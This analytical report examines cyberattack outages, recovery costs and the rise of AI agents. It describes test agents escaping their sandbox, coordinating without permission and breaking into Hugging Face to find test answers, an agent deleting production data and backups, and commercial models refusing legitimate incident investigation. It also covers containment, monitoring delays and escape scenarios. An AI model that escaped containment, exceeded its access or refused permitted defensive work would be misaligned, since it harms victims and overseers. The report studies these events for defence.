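The 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid may have caused only a short outage because the attackers' plan failed, rather than because they held back. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes an analysis of the attack by Joe Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos. The attackers had a tool for disabling protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a surge can damage it. Slowik thinks they expected engineers to restore power by hand, as in 2015, and wanted the relays to be off when they did. Restoring power could then have wrecked the equipment and extended the outage from an hour to months. The tool failed because of errors in its code, and the attackers reached fewer control systems than they had intended. Slowik inferred their plan from the malware, and he accepts that other safeguards might have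 prevented the damage even if the tool had worked.

The second wave of the attack on Kyivstar also failed, as did the attack in April 2022. Mandiant's researchers and Ukrainian officials count dozens of unsuccessful attempts on the grid, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Russia was bombing power stations, so it had no obvious wish to spare Ukrainians a blackout. From 2022 on, at least, failure explains the record better than restraint does, although the attackers may also have given these attacks low priority.

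The attacks failed partly because defenders restored power by hand, disconnected Kyivstar's equipment in time and spotted later break-ins. They also failed because the attackers made mistakes. In 2016 the attackers used a tool with faulty code, and in 2023 they launched two attacks that interfered with each other, and they overlooked the variety of Kyivstar's equipment. A team that had tested its tools on the same equipment could have avoided most of these errors.

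## What do AI agents change?

The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid and Kyivstar spent months preparing, and some of their tools still failed. AI agents could prepare faster and try many more approaches. They can also help defenders find flaws and investigate break-ins. The most detailed evidence on both attack and defense comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted four and a half days, and Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, although the agents weren't trying to destroy anything.

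### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped the isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers.

METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's own timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, an average of one every 11 seconds.

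Most of the agents' actions failed, but when one route was blocked they tried another, and they needed only a few successes. They spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's network and gained administrative control over several groups of servers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Some ordinary precautions worked. The agents twice failed to get into the main production database because it accepted connections only from approved addresses. Hugging Face's staff ended the intrusion by shutting down the service the agents had entered through and cutting off their internal access.

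The only customer content the agents read was answers to cybersecurity challenges, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said the attacker "wasn't trying to break things". According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, every destructive command the attacker sent to the company's cloud systems was marked as a simulation.

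Hugging Face still had to replace its passwords and access keys, tear down the compromised groups of servers and rebuild about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that the clean-up took longer than expected because the agents had left harmless test code around the network that looked a lot like malware. Whenever staff couldn't tell the two apart, they rebuilt the machine.

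iTnews doesn't say how long the rebuild took. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published three days after the attack ended, says it had already rebuilt the compromised machines. The post-mortem that iTnews describes came out on 28 July. If the rest of the rebuild was finished by then, it took about two weeks at most.

The repair work at Hugging Face depended on how much the attacker might have touched, whereas in the earlier wiper attacks it depended mainly on how much the attacker had destroyed. Agents that leave thousands of traces, many of them meaningless, can force a long recovery without breaking any machines. If the agents at Hugging Face had been trying to cause an outage, they might not have needed much more access, since the attackers who hit Stryker wiped its devices using an administrator's ordinary tools.

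### Faster attacks on more targets

AI agents should make the most difference at organisations that a simple worm would have failed to enter. A worm like NotPetya carries a fixed set of tools and can't infect a machine where none of them work, but an agent can look for another way in. AI can't do much to speed up the fastest malware, which already spreads about as fast as a network allows. In 2017, NotPetya took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds.

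Preparation could also become much shorter. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 may have been inside the power companies' networks for six months or more. OpenAI's agents went from their first move to administrative control of Hugging Face's servers in under five days. This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because a cloud company's systems are all software, much of it public. Power companies use equipment that varies from one substation to the next, and an agent would need a copy to practise on, as human attackers do. Still, an attacker that needs only days to prepare a strike can lose its access often and keep hitting repaired systems.

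The number of agents also matters. The 2015 attack on three power companies took about 20 people. If an agent could do one person's job, 700 agents would make up 35 such teams, enough to attack about a hundred companies at once. Each victim would then find it harder to borrow engineers from other companies.

The July attack fell far short of that. The 700 agents directed most of their effort at one company, and their 17,600 actions come to only about 25 each. They often repeated steps that had already worked, probably because parallel copies lost track of one another. They filled logs with incoherent text and left behind encryption keys that made the attack easier to reconstruct. They wanted the answers to one test but got only partial answers to another. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers described the attack as noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

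Some of those weaknesses are probably temporary. The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body that wrote the post-mortem, accepts that its observations may not hold as models improve or when skilled people direct them. Agents have also been active outside Hugging Face. Franzen reports that agents calling themselves OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki, and that researchers then found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate without permission. None of this caused an outage comparable to those in the recovery records, but it shows agents can be active on many sites before anyone connects the incidents.

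The most worrying of these targets was RubyGems, a site where programmers download shared packages of Ruby code. Researchers linked OpenAI's agents to hundreds of malicious packages there in May 2026. RubyGems had not confirmed the link by mid-September, according to *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese article on Amodei's warning. A successful attack on such a site could reach every company that installed an infected package, as NotPetya reached companies through M.E.Doc.

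### Who finds the flaws first

Human attackers often run out of ways to break in, but AI agents may find new ones quickly. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its agents got around the repairs to its internal server within about two days.

Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws before attackers do. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them during audits with OpenAI's and Google's models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

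As of 26 October, the only successful attacks SC Media UK had reported were on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. The precautions may have worked, or attackers may have been slower than people feared. Either way, some users lost service at sites that nobody had attacked. On a recovery curve, this appears as a small, planned dip that the owners accepted to avoid a deeper one. If AI finds serious flaws in common software every month, these dips could add up to a significant loss of service, even if defenders always protect their systems before attackers reach them.

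A fix also protects only the machines where it is installed. WannaCry and Conficker spread after Microsoft had released fixes for the flaws they used. Finding a flaw faster doesn't help a hospital that needs weeks to test an update before installing it. AI therefore helps defenders most where they can update every machine themselves, as cloud companies can, and least where thousands of owners each have to install the fix.

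### An alert is not a response

Hugging Face spotted its intruders much sooner than most of the earlier victims. Criminals spent eight weeks in the Irish health service's network before they struck, and Kyivstar's attackers were inside for about seven months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had two and a half days. The company was using AI models to sort through its security signals, and they connected several weak signals into evidence of an attack. But the system did not mark the alert as critical, so it did not page the on-call team immediately, and the company says it lost valuable time as a result. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

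OpenAI was slower, though the agents were its own and it had the earliest warning.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Monitoring alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| 4 July | The agents' activity made an internal server unavailable |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI took the server offline and tightened access |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
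| 8 July | Agents reached the internet by a new route |
| 9–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and took its first steps to contain the agents |

Twenty-three days passed between the first alert and those first steps. The sensors worked, but the people who saw the alert didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

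*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a report for the American research institute RAND, had described this gap a year earlier. It found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It also warned that containment may fail if the system gains significant resources before anyone detects it. On-call engineers at AI companies see agents do odd things every day, so without an agreed threshold they can easily dismiss another one.

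### Repair speeds up less than investigation

AI helped Hugging Face most after the attack. Its staff ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruders had done and which passwords they had accessed. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The staff had trouble getting that help at first because the leading commercial models they tried refused much of the work. The models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) now advises companies to choose and test such a model before they need it. This takes fairly little effort and could prevent a long delay during an outage.

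How much faster investigation shortens an outage depends on what remains to be done afterwards. Suppose investigation normally takes *I* days, AI makes it *s* times as fast, and the work of restoring machines takes *H* days. If the restoration can't start until the investigation ends, the total is

*T* = *I*/*s* + *H*

If investigation takes three days and restoration takes seven, recovery takes ten days. If AI cuts the investigation to three hours, recovery still takes just over seven days. However fast the investigation becomes, recovery can't take less than the restoration time, *H*.

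Where engineers can restore machines remotely, AI can reduce *H* as well, because software can rebuild a server from a clean copy as easily as it can attack one. But a computer that won't start still needs a person beside it, while AI may be able to speed up every part of the attack. Agents would therefore favour the attacker most in an outage like CrowdStrike's, and defenders have the best chance of keeping up in a cloud outage.

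Repair also depends on having something to restore from. In 2026, an AI agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production data and its backups. A person may notice such a mistake after the first deletion, but software can go on to the next one before anyone checks. An isolated backup would limit the damage whether the agent was malicious or just confused.

### Amodei's warning and the replies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei warned that in six to twelve months (March to September 2027), a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a large group of hijacked devices that obey an attacker's commands. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed the same day that they should.

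Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning". He complained that Amodei didn't explain how the agents would break into so many machines, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape the police (Johnson 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). Greg Notch of the security firm Expel told Sabin something similar and called a malicious swarm "far-fetched".

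The critics' more specific replies are better tests of the warning.

Numa Dhamani argues convincingly that the internet runs on too many different technologies for a single takeover. No one flaw works everywhere, and an agent that had to find a new one for each kind of system would take longer and be easier to detect. But some layers of the internet are much less varied than the whole. A flaw in PHP could affect a majority of websites without affecting phone networks. The resulting outage could be the worst on record, even though it would fall well short of a takeover of the internet.

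**The need for computing power.** Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, says there is "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves elsewhere and run there, because they need machines that are in effect supercomputers. This answers a claim by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, that a deployed model would copy itself to thousands of computers and nobody could unplug it.

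Tait is probably right about the largest models for now, but an agent can do damage without moving its model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the models behind them ran in OpenAI's own research environment. The hijacked devices in a botnet only have to carry out simple commands. Smaller models are also catching up, and Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 on its own machines. An attacker would still have to pay for computing power or steal it, so cost limits the size of a swarm more than whether one can exist.

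**Cutting agents off.** If agents depend on a commercial model, its provider can monitor and stop them. Rob T. Lee told Sabin that this was "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Providers have no such control over agents that run on open models, though Lee thinks the cost of computing would still limit them. Anthropic has already seen criminals switch to open models after its own refused to help them. A provider also has to notice the agents before it can stop them. In July, OpenAI took its first containment steps a week after Hugging Face had removed the agents from its systems.

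The critics make the stronger case about the entire internet. Amodei's prediction extrapolates from agents that had their safeguards off and targeted one software company, and it skips the hard steps between that and the entire internet. But the critics' replies are much weaker against the possibility of a long outage at many organisations that share a supplier. Rahul Madduluri thinks persistent swarms could already cause "many billions in damage", and his scenario only requires them to compromise a few widely used software companies. RubyGems and PHP are more relevant to that narrower claim than the size of Anthropic's supercomputers.

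### Would an agent keep the internet running?

An agent that depends on the internet would seem to have a reason not to break it. Its model runs in a data centre that needs electricity and a connection, and a botnet is useless if its devices can't receive commands. An agent that wants to keep working should therefore avoid causing the general collapse that would be hardest to recover from.

Ordinary botnets fit part of this argument. In March 2026 the US Justice Department, with German and Canadian authorities, acted against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices. Most were cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, and 字母榜 points out that such devices may keep working for their owners while someone else controls them. The operators made money by renting out the devices, so they had a reason to keep them running.

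But the same operators used those devices for hundreds of thousands of attacks, mostly by flooding a target with traffic until real users couldn't reach it. An attacker can take down a hospital, a bank or a rival's website while keeping the internet running, so the argument applies at most to the systems the attacker itself needs.

An agent's interest in a working network gives weak protection against accidents when hundreds of agents share that network. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents knocked out the server they were using to exchange messages and reach outside systems. Their combined use overloaded it, which could have happened without any agent intending it.

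The argument also applies only to agents that care about the future. An agent that is trying to pass a test may have no use for the internet once the test is over. A saboteur may accept losing its own connection if the target loses more, and an agent can leave behind a wiper that does damage without a connection. The argument is still a reason to think a deliberate, permanent shutdown of the whole internet is less likely. It is much less reassuring for any single organisation, and nearly all the outages in the recovery records affected single organisations or the customers of one.

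### Stopping the agent

Containing an agent, if it works, takes far less work than repairing what it breaks. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments. Limiting the damage therefore depends more on stopping agents after they escape.

According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI has built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Stopping an earlier agent that got online took two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, and in the summer nearly all of the 23-day delay was spent noticing the problem and judging how serious it was. A faster switch would have changed little unless the staff on duty on 27 June had been willing to use it.

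The system also works only on OpenAI's own computers. It can't halt a model that someone else is running, or malware that an agent has already planted.

Halting a widely used model could itself cause an outage. Companies increasingly use commercial models to write code and watch for intruders. If a provider stopped a model because some of its agents had gone rogue, customers might lose the tools they needed for the repair, much as Cloudflare's customers struggled to log in and switch away during its outage. The model that Hugging Face ran on its own machines would have kept working through such a halt, which is a second reason, besides the refusals, to have a self-hosted model ready.

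In October 2026 the US standards agency NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency issued guidance on rogue AI agents. It lists ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Including recovery is welcome, because the debate about rogue agents has mostly been about containing them. But companies can ignore voluntary practices, and the least prepared are probably the most likely to do so.

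After the Hugging Face attack, the Cloud Security Alliance advised companies to set up an emergency shutdown for their riskiest AI agents within a week, and to make sure it works independently of the agent. Within a month, they should test how quickly they can rebuild from clean copies. The Alliance also recommends rebuilding rather than trying to reconstruct every step an agent took, since some of the evidence may be hallucinated. Hugging Face's experience supports rebuilding, but it would be expensive for a hospital whose machines run software that nobody has installed from scratch in ten years.

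Governments would find it harder to decide how to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played the president's national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient and that responding effectively to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible once it had spread so widely.

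Some of that pessimism came from the scenario, which started with the agents already spread across many systems. The difficulty of assigning blame looks more realistic. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. It found out four days later because OpenAI told it. A foreign military or a criminal group would have no such reason to admit responsibility.

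### Shutting down the internet

If nobody could stop the agents at their source, a government might consider disconnecting the networks they use. In November 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND examined an internet shutdown as a response to rogue AI. But a shutdown would itself be an outage, and a larger one than any in the recovery records.

Organisations already shut down their own systems to stop attacks, though on a smaller scale. Hugging Face shut down one service to get the agents out, and the Irish health service switched off all its IT systems. This made sense in both cases because it stopped the attack and people outside the organisation could still help. A national or global shutdown would take away much of that help.

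A rough calculation shows when a shutdown could be worth it. Suppose agents would otherwise keep a share *d* of services down for *T* days, and a complete shutdown lasting *S* days has a probability *q* of ending the attack. Counting only lost service, the shutdown is better if

*S* < *q* · *d* · *T*

If an attack by AI agents would keep 10% of services down for 30 days, it would do as much damage as three days without any service. Shutting down all services to end the attack would then be worthwhile only if the shutdown lasted less than three days, assuming it was certain to work. If it had a 50% chance of working, the limit would be a day and a half.

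Even that understates the harm of the shutdown, because losing everything at once is worse than losing a tenth of everything for ten times as long. When 10% of hospitals are down, the others can take their urgent patients.

A shutdown also probably wouldn't have a high chance of success. Disconnecting infected machines stops agents from sending them new commands but doesn't remove the malware. Unless technicians removed it during the shutdown, the attack could resume when the network came back. They would have to work without remote access, as Facebook's engineers did during its 2021 outage, and they couldn't download fixes or clean copies of software.

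The internet also has no single off switch. Thousands of separate companies and governments run its networks, and this variety makes a coordinated shutdown difficult, as it does a takeover. A partial shutdown might cut off many of the people trying to stop the agents while still leaving the agents a way around it.

Shorter and narrower disconnections are easier to justify. Blocking two sites restored the FAA's network in November 2026, and a hospital can disconnect from one infected supplier without losing the rest of the internet. These disconnections work best if someone has decided beforehand which connections to drop and tested what still runs without them.

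### Keeping a way to work by hand

Manual fallback lets people continue a service without the computers that normally run it. *Military AI Cyber Agents* proposed non-digital backups for this reason, and participants in Smith and colleagues' exercise wanted more resilient infrastructure in place before any crisis. A smarter agent may find more flaws and evade more alarms, but it can't stop a nurse from reading a paper chart, so manual fallback, unlike most defences, doesn't have to improve as AI does.

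Working by hand can greatly reduce the service lost in an outage. Maersk and the attacked American hospitals managed roughly 80% of their normal work this way. At that level, a service loses about as much in five days without computers as in one day of complete stoppage. An attacker trying to cause harm by prolonging an outage would therefore have to keep the computers down five times as long for the same effect.

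This way of counting service ignores quality, and hospitals working on paper probably had more deaths. Mobile networks, card payments and cloud services can't be run by hand, so the closest substitute is a second supplier with different software or, for card payments, cash.

Manual skills also disappear if nobody uses them. Ukraine's grid operators still had them in 2015, but a company that automated its substations a generation ago may no longer employ anyone who can run them by hand, and it may have lost its spare staff when it replaced the old equipment. It could hire and train people again, and test them by running a few substations manually for a day each year, but that costs money every year for an emergency that may never come.

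## How large could the damage be?

NotPetya, probably the costliest cyberattack so far, did about $10 billion of damage, roughly what the world economy produces in 50 minutes. Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, think a worse version could have done about ten times as much. No attack has yet kept a large part of the economy down for months, so the damage from one has to be estimated. A simple calculation gives $135 billion for a six-month campaign, but changing a single assumption can lower the result to $14 billion or raise it to $675 billion.

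### From $10 billion to $100 billion

Halstead and Righetti found no systematic estimate of what WannaCry cost, so they made two of their own. For the first, they scaled up a study's estimate of £6 million for English hospitals, which gave about $1 billion worldwide. For an upper limit, they assumed that each of the 230,000 infected computers cost about $17,000, the same as a computer infected by NotPetya, which gave $4 billion. They have little confidence in either number. They estimate that NotPetya cost $3 billion to $10 billion, and they lean towards the top of that range.

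Both worms did less harm than they could have. WannaCry had its kill switch. NotPetya used the leaked American hacking tool only to move around inside a network, when it could also have used it to jump from one network to another. And both relied on a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Halstead and Righetti tried three ways of estimating the damage in 2017 without such limits:

| Method | Assumption | Damage |
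|---|---|---|
| Let WannaCry run on | Infections keep doubling every 1.2 hours | $66 billion after 6 more hours, $210 billion after 8 |
| Extend NotPetya's cost to Ukraine | Every country loses 0.5% of a year's output | $408 billion |
| Replace ruined computers | 5% of the world's 2 billion computers, at $500 each | $50 billion |

None of the three estimates is reliable. The WannaCry projection reaches $3.9 trillion after 13 hours, by which time the worm would have infected more computers than were vulnerable. In practice it would have slowed as it ran out of new targets and administrators disconnected their networks. The 0.5% figure comes from Ukraine's finance minister, and the head of the country's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" at the time. The replacement method leaves out lost business. Halstead and Righetti also give its result as $25 billion, although their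 inputs multiply to $50 billion.

The damage estimate also depends heavily on the cost per computer. The WannaCry projection uses nearly $9,000, whereas Lloyd's worm scenarios imply about $2,600. At the lower figure, eight more hours of WannaCry would have cost about $60 billion instead of $210 billion.

Halstead and Righetti estimate damage on the order of $100 billion. This is a sensible reading of the evidence, but it is a judgement, and a careful person could defend a figure half or twice as large. They think a worm released today would face stronger defences, because modern security software checks for suspicious behaviour as well as known malware. They therefore treat $150 billion as a rough upper limit.

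### What AI could add

Halstead and Righetti mainly ask how much the expected damage would rise if AI helped many more people write what they call elite exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite exploit infects a computer without any action by its user, gives the attacker remote administrator control, and works on software that runs on more than 10 million machines. They think the need for such an exploit is the main obstacle to another NotPetya. Both 2017 worms appeared within about two months of the leak that made such exploits public.

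Their model divides attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable states. The chance *p*ᵢ that group *i* releases a major worm in a given year is the probability that it is able to, times the probability that it wants to. If such a worm does damage *D*, the expected damage from the year's first one is

*E* = *D* · (1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ))

Suppose only two groups matter, and their chances of attacking in a given year are 10% and 20%. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, so a worm that causes $10 billion in damage has an expected cost of $2.8 billion a year. The model counts only the first attack because nobody knows whether that attack would lead others to copy it or companies to improve their security.

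Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, who have very good records in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025, and four experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second round that winter. The respondents considered a scenario in which publicly downloadable AI models with no safeguards enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write an elite exploit in three months.

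| Median answer for 2026 | No further AI progress | With that AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more: experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same: superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The risk model gives a smaller increase, of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first major worm. The upper end of each of its 90% intervals is 10 to 100 times the lower end.

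The totals in the last two rows look too high. Between 2009 and 2025, two worms cost at least $1 billion each. Together they averaged about $1 billion a year, a tenth or less of what respondents expected without further AI progress. Halstead and Righetti find those baseline answers implausible. Extreme cases may be part of the explanation. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in 2026, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage. No existing record could show whether that chance is 0.1% or 0.01%.

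The survey's ratios are more believable than its dollar amounts, since someone who overestimates the danger without AI probably overestimates it with AI too. By most measures, respondents estimated that AI raises the risk three- to fivefold. But the survey covered very few experts, and Halstead and Righetti chose them partly because they were easy to reach. Respondents had also read a shortened draft of the report, so their agreement with it is not fully independent.

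AI has since advanced faster than the respondents expected. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this much help in about 2031, and the median superforecaster in about 2029. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos produced working exploits 181 times for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier Anthropic model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative, but they don't think the scenario had come true when they wrote, because Anthropic had not released Mythos without safeguards.

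They expect the danger to be greatest in the first weeks or months after a more capable model comes out, when attackers could turn a new patch into an exploit within hours. They estimate that 90% of machines running common software take between two weeks and three months to install a patch. Over several years, more capable models could either increase or reduce the danger, because developers can also use them to remove flaws before selling the software.

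The analysis so far concerns people who use AI. The worms in the model can't rewrite themselves after release, and a clean-up follows each outbreak. These assumptions are already becoming less realistic. *AI and Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2026), from the US government's audit office, describes an emerging trend of AI agents carrying out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that researchers have built a prototype worm that learns as it spreads. The $150 billion limit is therefore a reasonable guide to the damage from a single large worm, but not from an agent that keeps attacking.

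### Why published totals are unreliable

Past losses ought to provide a check on these estimates. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects published figures for 24 events between 1998 and 2024 that each did at least $800 million of damage across many victims. The losses total about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, although subtotals elsewhere in the article add up to $378 billion. Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. Johansmeyer concludes that economies can absorb the cost of cyberattacks and that governments should put more effort into recovery.

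The totals support the hopeful inference if they are even roughly right, but many of the figures behind them are close to guesses. Ten of the 24 events have only one estimate, or several identical ones that may come from the same source. Many estimates come from web articles listing the worst computer viruses. The only source for a 1998 virus called Chernobyl gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", and Johansmeyer picked $1 billion. One of the five estimates for NotPetya is an offhand remark Johansmeyer made at an insurance workshop. The others run from $3 billion to $57 billion. The usual figure of $10 billion comes from a former White House adviser, and there is no public calculation behind it.

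The biggest problem is with the estimates for 1998 to 2004, which make up 82% of the total. For several of the largest worms of those years, Johansmeyer relied on a security firm called Mi2g, which never published its method and had a commercial reason to exaggerate. Mi2g's figures imply that losses grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. Halstead and Righetti point out that a regular survey of American organisations found 1.6-fold growth over the same period. Johansmeyer takes other experts' criticism of Mi2g as a sign of its credibility, which is hard to accept. The creator of Melissa, a 1999 worm, admitted in a plea agreement to more than $80 million of damage, but Johansmeyer sets that figure aside as an outlier and uses $1.3 billion.

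Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were ten or more times too high. An error that large would inflate the total and also weaken the evidence that the internet has become safer. On Johansmeyer's figures, losses averaged $42 billion a year from 1998 to 2004 and about $3 billion a year afterwards. Dividing the early figures by ten would lower the first average to about $4 billion, removing most of the improvement.

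Some recent figures are probably too low. The $1.6 billion for Change Healthcare is what its owner expected to lose, so it leaves out losses to the hospitals and doctors who went unpaid. For the CrowdStrike failure, Johansmeyer chose $1.7 billion over a rival estimate of $5.4 billion, though Delta alone lost about $500 million. The comparison with natural disasters still holds, since even the inflated total is about what disasters cost in one bad year. But the list contains no attack that kept much of the economy offline for months, so we can't use it to estimate what one would cost.

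### The cost of a six-month campaign

The following calculation is an illustration with round inputs. The world produces roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day. Suppose that 2% of this output depends on systems the attacker can reach, and that half of it stops when those systems are down. A day with all of them down then costs

$300 billion × 0.02 × 0.5 = $3 billion

If the attacker strikes once and every system takes ten days to repair, the damage is $30 billion. Now suppose it keeps coming back for 180 days, so that 25% of the exposed systems are down at any moment, as happens with ten-day repairs and a new hit 30 days after each one. The damage is

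$3 billion × 0.25 × 180 = $135 billion

This leaves out the outages at the start of the campaign, which would add about $17 billion if every system went down on the first day.

Exposing 2% of world output would take a very large attack. NotPetya's eight best-documented victims outside Ukraine reported $1.8 billion in losses. Given world output in 2017 and the same ten-day repairs, those losses imply that about 0.16% of output was exposed. The illustration therefore assumes an attack that exposes roughly twelve times as large a share of output as NotPetya did.

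Changing one input at a time gives the following results for the six-month campaign:

| Input | Low value | Starting value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output exposed | 0.2%: $14 billion | 2% | 10%: $675 billion |
| Exposed output that stops | 20%: $54 billion | 50% | 100%: $270 billion |
| Systems down at any moment | 10%: $54 billion | 25% | 50%: $270 billion |
| Length of the campaign | 60 days: $45 billion | 180 days | 365 days: $274 billion |

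Several of these values have some basis in past cases. An exposure of 0.2% is close to NotPetya's, and 20% is about what Maersk and the attacked American hospitals lost while they worked by hand. Ten per cent of systems would be down if hits came 90 days after each repair, and 50% would be down if repairs took 30 days. The highest exposure value and both length values are guesses.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the damage. Exposure matters most because it is the input we know least about. Its plausible values differ by a factor of 50, while those of the other inputs differ by a factor of five or six, except for world output, which is uncertain by only a few per cent. A single strike on 10% of output would cost $150 billion, which is more than six months of repeated attacks on 2% would cost. If the other inputs stayed the same, exposure would have to be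 about 4.4% for the damage to reach $300 billion, a figure consistent with Amodei's "hundreds of billions".

The inputs also affect each other. An attack that exposed 10% of output would create a shortage of technicians, and repairs might take 30 days instead of ten. Half of the systems would then be down at any moment, and the six-month damage would be $1.35 trillion, a little over 1% of annual world output. But the attacker would also have five times as many systems to keep attacking. If it could return to each system only 90 days after its repair, the share of systems down would fall back to 25% and the damage to $675 billion.

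Supply-chain losses would raise the total, and production made up later would lower it. The next table applies Lloyd's 45% and Crosignani and colleagues' fourfold multiplier to the $135 billion campaign, and then assumes that companies make up half of the loss, as Chile's did after its one-day blackout:

| Supply-chain losses | Nothing made up later | Half made up later |
|---|---|---|
| None | $135 billion | $68 billion |
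| 45% extra | $196 billion | $98 billion |
| Four times extra | $675 billion | $338 billion |

The bottom row is probably much too high, since the fourfold multiplier rests on doubtful arithmetic and fits a wide attack badly.

Making up half of the lost production seems plausible even in a six-month campaign, because each system works for about 30 days between outages. A factory with 25% spare capacity, whose customers will wait 20 days, can make up five of every ten days it loses. It could not do this if its suppliers were down whenever it was up. With Lloyd's multiplier and half of the production made up, the total is $98 billion, so the adjustments that seem most reasonable change the total much less than exposure does.

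### What money leaves out

Dollar totals count harm to rich people more heavily than the same harm to poor people. According to a Ukrainian official, NotPetya disabled about a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond repair. Yet the finance minister's estimate of the damage comes to only about $560 million, partly because incomes in Ukraine were a tenth to a twentieth of those in other affected countries. Halstead and Righetti think researchers should ideally measure the effect on people's welfare instead. Dollar totals also understate harm to small businesses, since one bankruptcy hardly changes a worldwide total. Surnow, in *Who Pays?*, expects small and foreign firms to suffer most from AI-powered attacks, because AI companies have given the best defensive models mainly to large organisations.

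These sums barely reflect deaths. Suppose an attack caught 100,000 people in hospital and raised their death rate by 1.27 percentage points, as American ransomware attacks did among Medicare patients. About 1,300 more of them would die, or between 400 and 2,100 given the uncertainty in that estimate. The number could be lower because Medicare patients are mostly over 65, or higher because neighbouring hospitals might be down too. Either way, the hospitals' lost income would be a small part of a $135 billion total.

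Some data have no market price. An accountant can value the servers that burned in South Korea's data centre, but not the work files of 125,000 officials. The same goes for the only copy of a court's evidence or a patient's scans from ten years ago.

An attacker could also alter records instead of deleting them. Suppose a hospital group with a million medication records learns that someone has altered a thousand, but doesn't know which. If checking one record takes five minutes, checking them all would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of one person's work. Retyping a thousand records that were visibly missing would take about 83 hours at the same rate. Doctors would have to treat every record as suspect until the check was finished, even though the system would appear to work normally and its recovery curve would be at 100%.

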